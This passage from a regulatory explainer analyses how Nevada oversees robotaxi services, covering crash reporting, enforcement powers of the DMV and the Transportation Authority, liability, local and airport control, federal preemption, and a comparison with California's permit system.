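But Nevada could have allowed referrals and still required the company to arrange the ride, at the same fare and with a similar wait. Under the rule, wheelchair users depend on other companies' accessible vehicles, which Brickl says are already scarce. She fears that robotaxis will make them scarcer by taking business from the services that provide them. If she is right, robotaxi companies would have fewer places to refer passengers, so Section 180 would require less of those companies as the need for accessible rides grew.

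## Who can act after a crash or a violation?

The federal regulator, NHTSA, has the strongest powers after a crash caused by bad automated driving, because it can demand information and order a recall. The Nevada DMV regulates the technology but can fine a company at most $2,500 for a violation. The NTA can impose much larger fines and suspend a permit, but the statute bars it from doing so over matters in the DMV's chapter. After a ride company's first year, Nevada's robotaxi laws no longer require it to report crashes to the DMV or the NTA.

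### The reports after one crash

Suppose that on Tuesday, 2 March 2027, an Ioniq 5 carrying a passenger brakes too late and hits the car in front. An ambulance takes the passenger to hospital. The table lists the reports that could follow, assuming that Aviari's first year of operation began with the launch on 2 December 2026.

| Report | From and to | Due | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | The officers who attend | After their investigation | People involved can ordinarily get a copy |
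| Federal crash report | Motional, most likely, to NHTSA | Within five days of learning of the crash | Yes, but the company can ask NHTSA to withhold some details |
| Test-crash report | The person responsible for the testing, to the DMV | 16 March 2027, for a test car only | No |
| Six-month report | Aviari to the NTA | Between 20 March and 2 July 2027, depending on the permit date | No |
| Twelve-month report | Aviari to the NTA | Between 20 September 2027 and 2 January 2028 | No |
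| Report on insurance limits | The NTA to the Legislative Commission | 1 December 2027 | Combined figures only |

The federal report comes first and contains the most information. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in the version that took effect in June 2025, covers crashes in which the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. If someone dies or goes to hospital, the company has five days to report. It has until the middle of the following month to report less serious crashes, and it need not report property damage of $1,000 or less. The order binds the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in it, and breaking it can cost a company more than $27,000 a day.

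NHTSA publishes the crash reports as data, but a company may claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. A Las Vegas resident could therefore learn that a Motional car had hurt someone in a given month, but not why the crash happened.

Motional would probably send the DMV nothing after a crash unless the car was being tested. Section 095 of the Nevada Revised Statutes' chapter on autonomous vehicles requires a company to report a crash within ten business days if it involves testing and either injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage. The company has to send the police report or, if there isn't one, the state's ordinary crash form. The DMV would therefore hear about such a crash if the Ioniq 5 had red test plates, but not if an identical car without them had the same crash, even with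 a passenger aboard.

One small exception is that Nevada's general traffic law requires a driver to send the DMV a crash form when the police don't investigate a crash that causes injury or substantial damage. The rule applies to all vehicles, but it is unclear who would fill in the form for an empty car. Police would almost certainly investigate the crash in this example.

#### What the NTA learns

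Under section 260 of Nevada's Chapter 706B, Aviari's two reports to the NTA must give the number of crashes and the highest, lowest and average amounts paid for injuries and for property damage. Aviari doesn't have to describe what happened or identify the software. If the passenger's claim is still open when Aviari reports, the report may count the crash but include no payment for it.

The reports also cover only the period when the $1.5 million insurance requirement applies, so Aviari can leave out a crash that happens while an empty car waits for its next request.

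Aviari's last report may be due before the period it must cover has ended. The company must report on its first 12 months of operation, but the last report is due 13 months after the NTA issued the permit, and a company may wait up to 120 days after receiving its permit to start service. If Aviari received its permit on 20 August 2026, the earliest possible date, the report is due about ten weeks before its first year of service ends, and the statute sets no later deadline for reporting crashes in those weeks. If the permit came just before the launch, the report is due after the first year ends.

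Zoox had a permit by 18 June 2025. If the NTA counts from that date, Zoox's last crash report was due in July 2026, before it had charged anyone a fare. The NTA could avoid this by restarting the count when paid service begins, though section 260 doesn't require it to.

#### After the first year

The NTA's regulations, as published by the Nevada Legislature, also require a confidential report every May on the services offered, the number of trips, the company's revenue bracket and any new products, but not on crashes. The crash-reporting period is tied to Aviari and doesn't restart when it adds a supplier. If Aviari adds another company's cars in 2028, section 260 won't require a crash report about them, even if their automated driving system is new.

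The NTA might learn of a serious crash indirectly, because a company that suspends its service for more than 48 consecutive hours must notify the agency within 48 hours of stopping. A passenger's complaint would also let the NTA inspect Aviari's crash records, but not proprietary information, which could easily include the sensor data that would explain the late braking.

The NTA went further than this in its July 2026 interim order for Tesla, which set a five-working-day deadline for reporting crashes. The draft order for Aviari has no such condition. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry tied crash reporting to section 260 when it announced the August approvals.

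### What the DMV can do

The DMV can impose a fine of up to $2,500 for a violation of the state's autonomous vehicle law or the DMV's regulations. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each uncertified car counts as a separate violation, a company with 20 of them could owe up to $50,000, which is still a modest sum for a robotaxi business.

Knowingly falsifying a document submitted to the DMV under the chapter is more serious. It is a gross misdemeanor, punishable in Nevada by up to 364 days in jail. The offence covers certificates of compliance as well as crash reports.

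The DMV might not even be able to impose the small fine for the March crash. One late stop doesn't prove that the car can't obey traffic law or reach a minimal risk condition. The department would need evidence of a repeated or built-in fault, and Motional would hold most of that evidence.

#### Can the DMV suspend a certificate?

The DMV's regulations don't provide for suspending a company's testing certificate or certificate of compliance, but they do let the DMV suspend the licence of a private certification facility. The grounds include a material misstatement in an application and wilful failure to follow the chapter. If the public interest requires it, the DMV can suspend a facility for up to 30 days before a hearing, and extend the suspension for good cause.

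The DMV is therefore better equipped to act against a facility that certified a robotaxi than against the company that built it. But the regulations don't provide for cancelling certificates that a suspended facility has already issued.

The DMV would still have some arguments for stopping a dangerous fleet. A certificate doesn't make an unfit car legal, because section 070 lets a car drive without a human operator only if it can actually reach a minimal risk condition. The department could also argue that its power to require a truthful certificate includes the power to withdraw acceptance of a false one. Nevada's Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies suspend licences in an emergency, and it defines "licence" broadly.

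A company could reasonably answer that the DMV wrote suspension rules for facilities and chose not to write them for anyone else, and that section 100 forbids the department to add requirements. The officials who promoted the 2017 law expected to ask companies to stop when a safety problem appeared. A company with a brand to protect would probably agree, but the law is much less help against one that refuses.

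### What the NTA can do

The NTA can impose fines of up to $100,000 per violation, 40 times the DMV's maximum. It can also suspend or revoke a permit, which would stop the paid rides. If it suspended Aviari's permit, every supplier whose cars ran under it would have to stop its paid rides, even if its cars had not caused the problem.

But section 280 allows all of these penalties only if the violation is wilful and endangers public safety "in a manner unrelated to the provisions of chapter 482A". The NTA would have a good case if Aviari knowingly sent out cars with broken seat belts. If Aviari knowingly sent out cars that ran red lights, the NTA would have to leave the matter to the DMV and its $2,500 fine, because Chapter 482A covers the cars' ability to obey traffic law.

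The second condition largely prevents the NTA from penalizing violations of Section 170 of the same chapter, which forbids an AVNC to connect a passenger to a car that doesn't comply with Chapter 482A. A company that breaks this rule has, almost by definition, created a danger related to Chapter 482A, so the NTA can find a violation but have no penalty to impose.

Lesser violations have a similar problem. If Aviari deliberately withheld its six-month crash report, the violation would be wilful, but the NTA would also have to show that the report's absence endangered the public. The statute also rules out criminal penalties for breaking Chapter 706B.

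Where the NTA can seek a fine, its staff file a complaint and the company has 15 days to answer. A hearing officer then proposes a decision to the commissioners, who consider the company's size, the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and any good-faith effort to fix the problem. The staff can also settle for an agreed amount if the commissioners approve.

#### The 60-day suspension

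The NTA's regulations give it much broader power to suspend permits than the statute does. Under section 315, the NTA may suspend any AVNC permit for up to 60 days for "good cause", meaning any condition or event that endangers or may endanger public safety. The rule doesn't require a violation, wilful or otherwise, and has no exception for driving technology. On its face, it would let the NTA stop Aviari's service the day after the March crash.

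It is doubtful that the suspension would survive in court. A regulation can't give an agency a power that the statute withholds, and section 080 of Chapter 706B forbids NTA regulations that conflict with Chapter 482A or regulate any matter in it. The NTA could reply that section 280 limits punishment, whereas a short suspension only protects the public while officials investigate. That distinction makes sense for a fire at the depot, for example. It is harder to defend when the suspension is based on how the car drives, because the statute lists suspension among the penalties it restricts.

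Even so, the rule gives the NTA some leverage, because Aviari would have to persuade a court to lift the suspension. Many companies would rather spend that time showing the regulator a fix.

### May the NTA control where and how the cars drive?

Under a condition in the August announcement, a company needs the NTA's approval before it changes its operational design domain, its geofence or its "operating parameters". This condition seems to intrude on the DMV's authority. Under section 110 of Chapter 482A, only the DMV may impose a requirement relating to the technology of an autonomous vehicle, and a requirement from any other government body is void.

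The case against the condition starts with the definition of an operational design domain in the DMV's chapter. The domain is part of the system's design, so Motional's engineers change it by improving the system. If they need the NTA's approval to do so, the NTA is arguably regulating the technology. The term "operating parameters" is even vaguer and could include how fast the car drives or when it stops.

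On the other side, the NTA can argue that it is only defining the service it has permitted. Chapter 706B exempts a company from the taxi rules only for services "within the scope of the permit", so a permit must have a scope. The condition stops Aviari from selling rides on Interstate 15 until the NTA agrees, but it doesn't stop Motional from driving an empty Ioniq 5 there if the car meets the DMV's requirements. The Legislature also expected the NTA to consider the operational design domain, because section 270 directs it to do so when it judges complaints about a passenger's route.

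The second argument works well for the geofence, which is a map of where the company sells rides, but less well for the operating parameters. Much would depend on why the NTA refused a change. It would be regulating the business if it kept Aviari off the highway because the company's insurance didn't cover highway rides, but if it doubted that Motional's software could merge safely, it would be making the judgement that section 110 reserves for the DMV.

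No ruling appears to settle the question. The draft order for Aviari in the Nevada Transportation Authority's August papers limits rides to the operational design domain but has no clause on approving changes. The commissioners may have added one at the meeting, or the department may have been describing what it thought the limit implied. Someone could ask the authority for a declaratory order, but it can decline to answer. The companies have little reason to start a dispute while they are getting the approvals they want.

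The NTA took a narrow view of its powers when the taxi companies raised safety. In Aviari's case, the chairman, Vaughn Hartung, wrote on 14 August that the law assigns oversight of automated driving systems' performance "elsewhere", citing section 110. That reasoning would make it harder for the NTA to justify later refusing a larger service area because of how the cars drove.

In an order dated 28 July in Waymo's case, Hartung refused to consider past safety performance and noted that the rules on suspension, revocation and enforcement apply once a company has its permit. But the powers under those rules exclude dangers related to Chapter 482A. Evidence of bad driving is therefore premature if an objector brings it before the permit is issued, and the NTA may be unable to act on it afterwards.

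### Zoox's crash in April 2025

A crash in Las Vegas has already tested these arrangements. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car that had approached its lane from the side. Zoox's system predicted that the car would keep moving, but the car stopped, and the robotaxi couldn't brake in time. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

Zoox paused its driverless operations, traced the fault, installed a software fix and resumed driving. It then announced a recall of the software in 270 vehicles on 6 May, 28 days after the crash. The recall notice described a risk that the system would wrongly predict another car's movement, mainly at speeds above 40 miles per hour.

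The recall took place under the federal vehicle safety act. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and fix the defect free of charge. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall may involve only a software update. If a company denies a defect, NHTSA can investigate, demand documents and eventually order a recall, but the company first gets a chance to contest the finding. The process can take many months.

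Nevada's agencies played a minor role. Zoox hadn't yet opened its Las Vegas service to the public, so the crash presumably counted as a test crash. If the damage exceeded $750, Zoox had until 22 April to report it to the DMV, and the DMV's confidentiality rule would have kept that report from the public. Section 260 didn't require a report to the NTA, because the car wasn't carrying or collecting a passenger. Neither agency appears to have announced a penalty. The NTA gave Zoox its permit for free rides six weeks after the recall.

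Supporters of Nevada's approach can fairly point out that Zoox fixed a dangerous fault within a month, and that a state investigation might not have found it sooner. Federal law also applied to every affected vehicle, including those outside Nevada. But the fix was fast because Zoox stopped its own cars and reported its own defect after a crash that hurt nobody. It is hard to tell from this case what would happen if a company blamed the other driver and kept its cars on the road. California's regulators faced a less cooperative company in 2023, when they suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

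### Who gets the ticket?

If an Ioniq 5 runs a red light, the passenger shouldn't get the ticket, because starting the ride doesn't make them the driver. Motional owned the cars in the supervised service. If it still does, it is the most obvious company to ticket, but neither chapter specifies which company an officer should cite.

The DMV's definition of an operator, whoever causes the car to engage, supports roughly the same conclusion. Read literally, it could mean the passenger who taps "start", the Motional employee who put the car into service, or Motional itself. But the definition applies only "for purposes of this chapter", so a traffic court wouldn't have to use it. Section 200 treats the automated driving system as performing a driver's physical acts, but software can't pay a fine, so that section doesn't settle who is responsible either.

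An officer who stops an empty test car can find out who is responsible for it, because the company must keep the testing certificate in the car where an officer can examine it. The regulations have no such rule for cars in regular service, so an officer who stops one would have to rely on the registration, the markings or the 24-hour contact that the NTA required for first responders.

A ticket also has weaker consequences for a company than for a human driver, who can collect demerit points and lose their licence. A robotaxi has no driver's licence, and neither state agency has a rule requiring a review after a certain number of tickets. Enough tickets might help the DMV show that a car isn't capable of obeying traffic law.

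### Who pays for the injury?

Because Chapter 706B has no rule on who is liable for a crash, the injured passenger would have to rely on ordinary law. They could claim that Motional or Aviari was careless, or that the automated driving system was a defective product. If the driver in front had reversed into the Ioniq 5, that driver might be liable instead.

Section 090 of Chapter 482A protects two kinds of company. The first is a carmaker whose vehicle was converted into an autonomous one by a third party. The carmaker isn't liable for defects that the conversion caused. Hyundai might try to use this rule, but an injured passenger could answer that the Ioniq 5 robotaxi isn't a third party's conversion because it is a joint product of Hyundai and Motional, which Hyundai controls.

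The section also protects the developer of an automated driving system from liability for defects that an unauthorized third party introduces by modifying the system. If a hacker altered Motional's software and caused the March crash, Motional could rely on this protection. It would lose the protection if the defect that caused the injury was already in the system, and a passenger might argue that the security hole the hacker used was that defect.

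A lawsuit could also uncover evidence that Nevada's regulators never see. The passenger's lawyers could ask a court to make Motional produce its sensor recordings, software history and internal analysis of the crash. A court order also overrides the DMV's confidentiality rule. But most injury claims settle before trial, and a settlement can keep that evidence private.

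## What can local governments, the airport and the federal government decide?

Las Vegas and Clark County can't ban Motional's robotaxis, limit their number or charge a special fee for them, because state law bars local governments from making such rules. The county still controls access to the airport, and casinos decide which cars may use their driveways. The federal government regulates the vehicles but not the ride service, though Congress could take over some of what Nevada now regulates.

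### What a city or county may not require

The Strip is in unincorporated Clark County, while Downtown is in the City of Las Vegas. Without preemption of local rules, an Ioniq 5 driving the few miles between them might have to meet two sets of robotaxi rules.

Two sections of state law prevent that. Section 110 of Chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes voids any local rule about automated driving technology. It also bars local governments from imposing a tax, a fee or "any other requirement" on an autonomous vehicle or its operator. Under Section 290 of Chapter 706B, a local government can't require the permit holder, in this case Aviari, to get a second permit for what the state permit already allows. It also can't impose a requirement on the company unless the same requirement applies to everyone who drives in the area.

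The table applies these sections to some measures that a local government might want.

| Local measure | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary business licence for Aviari | Yes | Section 290 allows it on the same terms as for other businesses |
| Closing a street to all traffic for a race | Yes | The closure applies to every driver |
| Closing the same street to robotaxis only | No | It singles out robotaxis |
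| A cap on robotaxis along the Strip | No | It singles out robotaxis |
| A charge of 50 cents per robotaxi ride | No | Both sections ban special fees |
| A duty to give the city trip data | No | Other drivers have no such duty |
| A pick-up rule for taxis, ride-hailing cars and robotaxis | Probably not, for robotaxis | It doesn't apply to private motorists |

As the last row shows, treating robotaxis exactly like taxis isn't enough, because the comparison in section 290 is with "all persons who operate a motor vehicle". To keep robotaxis from stopping on a crowded block, a city would have to ban everyone from stopping there.

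Section 290 says that "nothing in this section" prevents a local business licence or an airport fee. The ban in section 110 is in a different chapter and has no such exceptions, so a company could argue that it bans the licence and the fee. The argument is weak, because the same 2017 bill created both sections, and the exceptions would be pointless if section 110 cancelled them.

The county has complained about its position. Its spokesperson told Gioino in August that the county was still working out how best to accommodate robotaxis. The annual assessment that robotaxi companies pay the state won't help the county, because the NTA may spend it only on regulating those companies.

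There is a good case for barring local governments from setting technical rules. A car can't sensibly follow one braking policy on the Strip and another Downtown, and a city under pressure from taxi companies could use technical rules to keep competitors out. The ban on special fees is harder to defend. A modest charge per ride wouldn't change how the car drives, and it could pay for emergency calls and kerb space as the fleets grow. The state could have limited such a fee to the county's actual costs instead of banning it.

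The Taxicab Authority has even less say, because permitted robotaxi companies are exempt from the taxi laws it enforces.

### What firefighters and police can count on

If an empty Ioniq 5 stops where firefighters need to park an engine in front of a hotel on the Strip, they would have no driver to ask to move it. They would have to call the 24-hour emergency contact that the NTA requires each company to provide.

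The county could not have imposed this duty on robotaxi companies alone, so its fire department depends on the NTA to impose it. The NTA's legal basis for doing so is fairly safe, because a telephone contact has little to do with the technology that only the Nevada DMV may regulate.

The Nevada Department of Business and Industry's announcement of the requirement sets no time limit for answering or for moving the car. It also puts the duty on Aviari, although it is Motional's staff who know the car. If Aviari's contact has to find someone at Motional first, firefighters could lose minutes. Motional's remote employees can only give the car guidance, so if its automated driving system has failed, someone may have to come and drive it away or tow it.

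Unlike Zoox's vehicle, the Ioniq 5 has a steering wheel, so a trained person could move it manually if Motional gave them a way to take control.

Police and firefighters can also close a road to everyone, including robotaxis. Nevada's traffic laws require drivers to obey an officer who is directing traffic, and a robotaxi must be able to obey those laws too. A local government can offer robotaxi companies information about road closures and ask them to use it, but it can't make them install a system that receives this information automatically.

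### The airport can say no

The county has much more power at Harry Reid International Airport. Section 290 lets an airport require a permit, charge a fee and set other conditions for robotaxi companies that want to operate there. A state permit doesn't override those requirements, even if its area includes the airport, as Aviari's does.

So far the Clark County Department of Aviation has welcomed robotaxis, as long as each company gets its own authorization. In September 2026, Zoox became the first to serve the airport, after several months of testing and mapping, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. The county's aviation director, James Chrisley, said the service would help the airport learn how robotaxis could work alongside its other transport. Waymo followed in October. Its passengers board in designated autonomous vehicle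 zones on the ground level of both terminals, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*.

The department decides where the cars stop. At Terminal 1, Zoox drops passengers off at the departures level and picks them up below baggage claim. At Terminal 3, it does both on the ground level. Signs direct travellers to these spots, according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers*.

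#### Why doesn't Motional go there?

Neither Motional nor the county appears to have explained why there are no airport trips. It seems unlikely that the department refused permission, since it has already admitted two of Motional's competitors. More likely, Aviari hasn't finished the approval process or hasn't started it.

The timing gives this some support. Waymo began serving the airport about two months after the NTA approved its application, but it was already serving airports in Phoenix and San Francisco. Motional has less experience running a driverless service and would need to prepare its cars for crowded terminal roads, where people stop suddenly, unload bags and step out between vehicles.

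Motional may also have commercial reasons to wait. Las Vegas had 38.5 million visitors in 2025, according to Gioino, and passengers from a few arriving flights could keep the whole fleet of fewer than two dozen cars busy. That would leave few cars for the casinos and shopping districts that Motional has chosen to serve first.

In January 2020, Motional's predecessor, Aptiv, was about to start picking up and dropping off selected passengers at the airport in self-driving cars, according to *McCarran trials self-driving* (Craig, 2020), which uses the airport's former name. The pilot shows that the airport was open to the technology early on. It provides little evidence about whether a driverless Ioniq 5 is ready for the terminals, because Aptiv used a different car and kept human supervisors in its Las Vegas robotaxis.

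#### What an airport permit can involve

The airport's general permit for ground transport gives an idea of the control the airport can have. The county commissioners approved the current version, which took effect in January 2023. Harry Reid International Airport's *AVI Permit Application* says that the permit runs month to month, until the end of 2027 at the latest, and that either side can end it with 30 days' written notice. "AVI" stands for automated vehicle identification, a system that recognizes vehicles by their transponders.

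Vegas Loop, which carries passengers in Teslas through tunnels under the city, obtained this permit in January 2026. It could immediately drop passengers off at the airport, but it couldn't pick anyone up until each car had a transponder, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Boring Co. Vegas Loop begins Reid airport rides*. The airport assigned Vegas Loop a pick-up area that limousines and shuttles already used.

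It isn't clear whether Zoox and Waymo use the same permit or have separate agreements. If a robotaxi company has the general permit, the airport can end its access after a month without proving a violation. The NTA must meet much stricter conditions to revoke a state permit.

The airport may not be able to set technical requirements, though, because Section 110 reserves requirements about automated driving technology for the DMV, and the airport exception is in the other chapter. If the airport demanded a particular sensor, a company could argue that the demand was unlawful, and the airport could reply that it was setting terms for the use of its own property. Rules about where cars may stop and how many may wait would be much harder to challenge, and a company that wants airport passengers has good reason to cooperate anyway.

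### Casinos and their driveways

Nevada's preemption rules bind governments, so they don't force a casino to let robotaxis onto its land. Chapter 482A covers only public roads, so it normally doesn't apply to a casino's private driveway or garage. The owner can generally turn robotaxis away, send them to a particular entrance or charge for access, as it can with other commercial vehicles.

This matters on the Strip because many passengers begin and end their trips inside resort property. At Resorts World and Encore, for example, the supervised service that Motional and Uber started in March used the resorts' own ride-hailing zones. Downtown, the cars used the public kerb, where the city's ordinary stopping rules apply and the cars don't need a casino's permission.

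Similarly, when Zoox's service opened to the public in September 2025, passengers could travel only between approved places, including Resorts World, Luxor, New York-New York and the entertainment centre AREA15 (Fortune, 2025). Approved stops make the driving easier, because the company can map the entrance and choose a safe place to wait. But passengers may have to walk a long way from their room to the right zone, and a hotel without an agreement may not be available as a stop.

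In the Lyft service, Motional's supervisors had driven by hand in these places. Before the company could remove them, its cars had to be able to drive themselves there and handle things like a blocked lane or a doorman's gestures. Motional later described testing pick-ups and drop-offs at the Strip's hotel casinos, at the kerb Downtown and in shopping districts.

A large casino company could therefore affect the service more than the city can. If it closed its pick-up zones to Motional, passengers at several neighbouring resorts might have to walk to another property. No state agency could use the AVNC permit to reopen the zones. The company would have reason to hesitate, though, because guests who can't easily get a ride may go elsewhere.

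### The usual federal and state division

The federal government normally regulates vehicle design, through NHTSA's standards and recalls, and the states regulate vehicle use. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws, set insurance requirements and regulate paid passenger transport. Automated driving makes this division less clear because the driving system is vehicle equipment, ordinarily a federal matter, but also does the job of a licensed driver, which states regulate.

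Under the existing federal preemption rule, 49 U.S. Code § 30103(b), a state generally can't apply its own standard to an aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal safety standard already covers, unless the two standards are identical. Nevada therefore couldn't set a different brake standard for the Ioniq 5. But no federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so the rule leaves room for Nevada's requirement that the car reach a minimal risk condition.

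Nevada's legislators expected the federal government to set standards for operating autonomous vehicles. Under section 080(3), if such standards exist, a car that can comply with them and with Nevada's traffic laws may drive "with a human operator" without meeting Nevada's own equipment and safety requirements.

Those four words create a problem for robotaxis. Section 070 separately requires an empty car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and section 080(3) doesn't remove that requirement for a car with no operator. A driverless Ioniq 5 might therefore have to meet Nevada's old requirement as well as the new federal standards, unless those standards preempted it.

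### What Congress could change

In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, but the Senate never passed it. The bill would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of automated driving systems unless their rules matched federal standards. States would have kept their laws on matters such as registration, licensing, insurance, crash investigations and traffic, as long as those laws didn't unreasonably restrict the vehicles' design or performance.

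Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. Like the earlier bill, it would greatly increase how many vehicles a manufacturer can sell under a federal exemption. The limit of 2,500 a year apparently still applied on 30 July 2026, when NHTSA approved Zoox's commercial exemption, so the bill had not become law by then. Motional would gain less than Zoox from a higher limit, because the Ioniq 5 needs no exemption.

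The table shows how a preemption rule with the 2017 wording would probably affect Nevada.

| Nevada provision | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Controls and warnings for Level 3 cars, section 482A.080(2)(a) | Displaced, because these are design requirements |
| Ability to reach a minimal risk condition, section 482A.080(2)(b) | Displaced, because this is a performance requirement |
| The company's certificate of compliance to the DMV | Kept for registration, but with much less to certify |
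| Insurance of $5 million for testing, section 482A.060 | Kept |
| Test-crash reports, section 482A.095 | Probably kept |
| AVNC permits, fares and insurance, Chapter 706B | Mostly kept |
| Limits on local rules, sections 482A.110 and 706B.290 | Mostly kept |

If federal law removed the minimal risk requirement (second row), a court would have to decide whether Nevada's exception to the human operator rule survived without it. It probably would, because the Legislature clearly meant to allow driverless cars, and a state rule requiring a human operator in a car designed to drive without one might also conflict with the federal law.

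A federal rule would also give companies grounds besides Nevada law for challenging the NTA's control over operating parameters. They could argue that a limit on speed or road type restricts the automated driving system's performance.

The effect of preemption on passenger safety would depend on what Congress put in place of the state rules. Nevada's technical requirements are so light that the state would lose little if a demanding NHTSA standard for automated driving replaced them. If Congress preempted them before NHTSA had such a standard, Nevada could lose even its minimal risk requirement.

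### What Nevada could change in 2027

Clark County's complaints are mainly for the Nevada Legislature to address in its 2027 session. A bill to let the county charge robotaxi companies for emergency services would have to amend both sections 110 and 290, because each bans special local fees. A bill to let Las Vegas limit robotaxis on its busiest streets would also have to amend both sections.

The working group that the Nevada DMV described in February 2026, part of the state's advisory committee on traffic safety, could propose such changes.

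The NTA could help firefighters and police in some ways without new legislation. It could write the 24-hour emergency contact requirement into its regulations, so that it applied to every future permit, and set a maximum time for answering calls. It could probably also require companies to send someone to a stranded car within a set time, since that concerns staffing rather than how the car drives.

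## How does California's two-agency system differ from Nevada's?

California also divides the job between a motor vehicle department and a transport regulator, but both agencies review evidence before a company can sell driverless rides. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission ("the Commission") decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The Nevada DMV accepts a company's own certification, but the California DMV can demand proof, refuse a permit, and restrict or suspend one it has issued because of how the cars drive.

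### Three permits from the California DMV

A company that wants to run driverless cars needs three permits from the California DMV: one for testing with a human supervisor, one for testing without a supervisor, and one for "deployment", or regular operation outside a test program. The department adopted its current rules in April 2026. It had first asked for public comments a year earlier and revised the text twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

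The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* governs the first two permits. To test with supervisors, a company must have $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance, the same amount as in Nevada. It must first test its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use, and describe its safety case, including cybersecurity, maintenance and incident response. Each supervisor must have held a valid licence for three years, with no at-fault injury crash in that time. Members of the public may ride in test cars, but only for free.

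Before the company can remove the supervisors, it must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with them aboard, throughout the operational design domain where it wants to test. The department then reviews data from those miles and can ask for more.

For the third permit, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless testing permit. The company must submit the year's crash reports, along with records of braking events and of cars that got stuck in traffic lanes. It must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and send local authorities a list of the public roads it will use, with the start date and hours.

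The table covers these permits and the Commission's permit for paid driverless rides.

| Permit | Main evidence | Who decides | Can the public object? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Insurance, safety case, qualified supervisors | California DMV | No protest procedure | 10 business days to check the paperwork, then a review with no fixed limit |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 supervised miles, test data, safety case | California DMV | No protest procedure | As above |
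| Deployment | 50,000 driverless miles, test data, safety case | California DMV | 30 days' public notice, but no protest procedure | 30 business days to check the paperwork, then a review |
| Paid driverless rides | Deployment permit, insurance, passenger safety plan | The Commission | Yes, within 20 days and on limited grounds | Seven to eight months for the first two companies |

California, like Nevada, doesn't give the cars a driving test. The company does the testing, and the department has to be satisfied from the results that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The standard is imprecise, but a California official applies it, whereas nobody in Nevada's government makes that judgement. The department may also bring in outside experts to read the safety case.

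The mileage requirement is less demanding than it looks. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every half a million miles, so an ordinary driver would usually cover 50,000 miles without one. A system somewhat worse than a human could also finish with a clean record. The miles are more useful for measuring smaller events, such as hard braking and stuck cars, which happen often enough to count.

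### The Commission's permits

A company with a DMV permit still can't carry passengers until the Commission licenses it as a charter-party carrier, the category California uses for limousines and similar services. It can then offer free rides through a pilot program, with or without supervisors. To charge for driverless rides, it needs a deployment permit from the Commission too.

A company applies for that permit by filing an advice letter, the main part of which is a passenger safety plan. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) describes the plan in detail. The company must explain how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach a person during the ride, and what happens if someone hostile approaches. It must also explain how these measures work for people with disabilities. Nevada's NTA asks for a general description of the service and its technology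 but does not require an equivalent plan.

The commissioners vote on a company's first application. Once they approve it, staff can approve changes, such as a larger area, if the revised plan follows rules the Commission has already set. The table shows how long this took in five cases.

| Application | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: parts of San Francisco | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
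| Waymo: San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo: parts of Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo: more of the Bay Area, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo: more of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, received the first of these permits. It allowed 30 cars to operate on selected San Francisco streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour, except in heavy rain or fog, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*.

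Anyone may protest an advice letter, but only on narrow grounds. In 2026 San Diego's public transport agency argued that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, pointing to a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. It also wanted cities to have a say in whether robotaxis came, and its taxi committee warned of lost jobs. Commission staff rejected both protests because they challenged the Commission's policy rather than Waymo's plan, and because the DMV is responsible for road safety.

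That is close to what happened to the taxi companies in Las Vegas. In either state, a right to protest doesn't help much if the objection is that there should be fewer robotaxis. But the San Diego agency's worry about outages may have had some effect. On 1 May, staff asked Waymo to explain how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo had to add its answer to the application before staff approved it.

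### Who can charge for driverless rides in California?

Waymo appears to be the only company that can charge for driverless rides in California. The manager of the Commission's transport licensing branch approved its expansion on 14 August 2026, effective that day. The approval added 12 counties, for a total of 18, according to the R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. San Diego and Sacramento were new markets. The approval sets where Waymo may charge, but customers may not yet be able to book a car everywhere in those counties.

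Uber's other partners are at earlier stages. Zoox had a pilot permit when the Commission described its position in September, so it could not charge for rides. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, may test empty cars and may carry passengers with a supervisor aboard. It may not carry passengers without a supervisor or charge for rides, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

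#### Changes the Commission is considering

The Commission opened a new review of its robotaxi rules in August 2025. Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed a first set of changes on 4 September 2026, and the Commission was still working on new rules at the end of October, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners adopt it.

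Under Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*, the Commission would:

- let companies in the driverless pilot serve airports, which they can't do now;
- require a company to show written permission from each airport and to address the airport's particular risks in its safety plan;
- publish the operating area, hours, road types, speeds and weather limits of more companies, including those in the driverless pilot;
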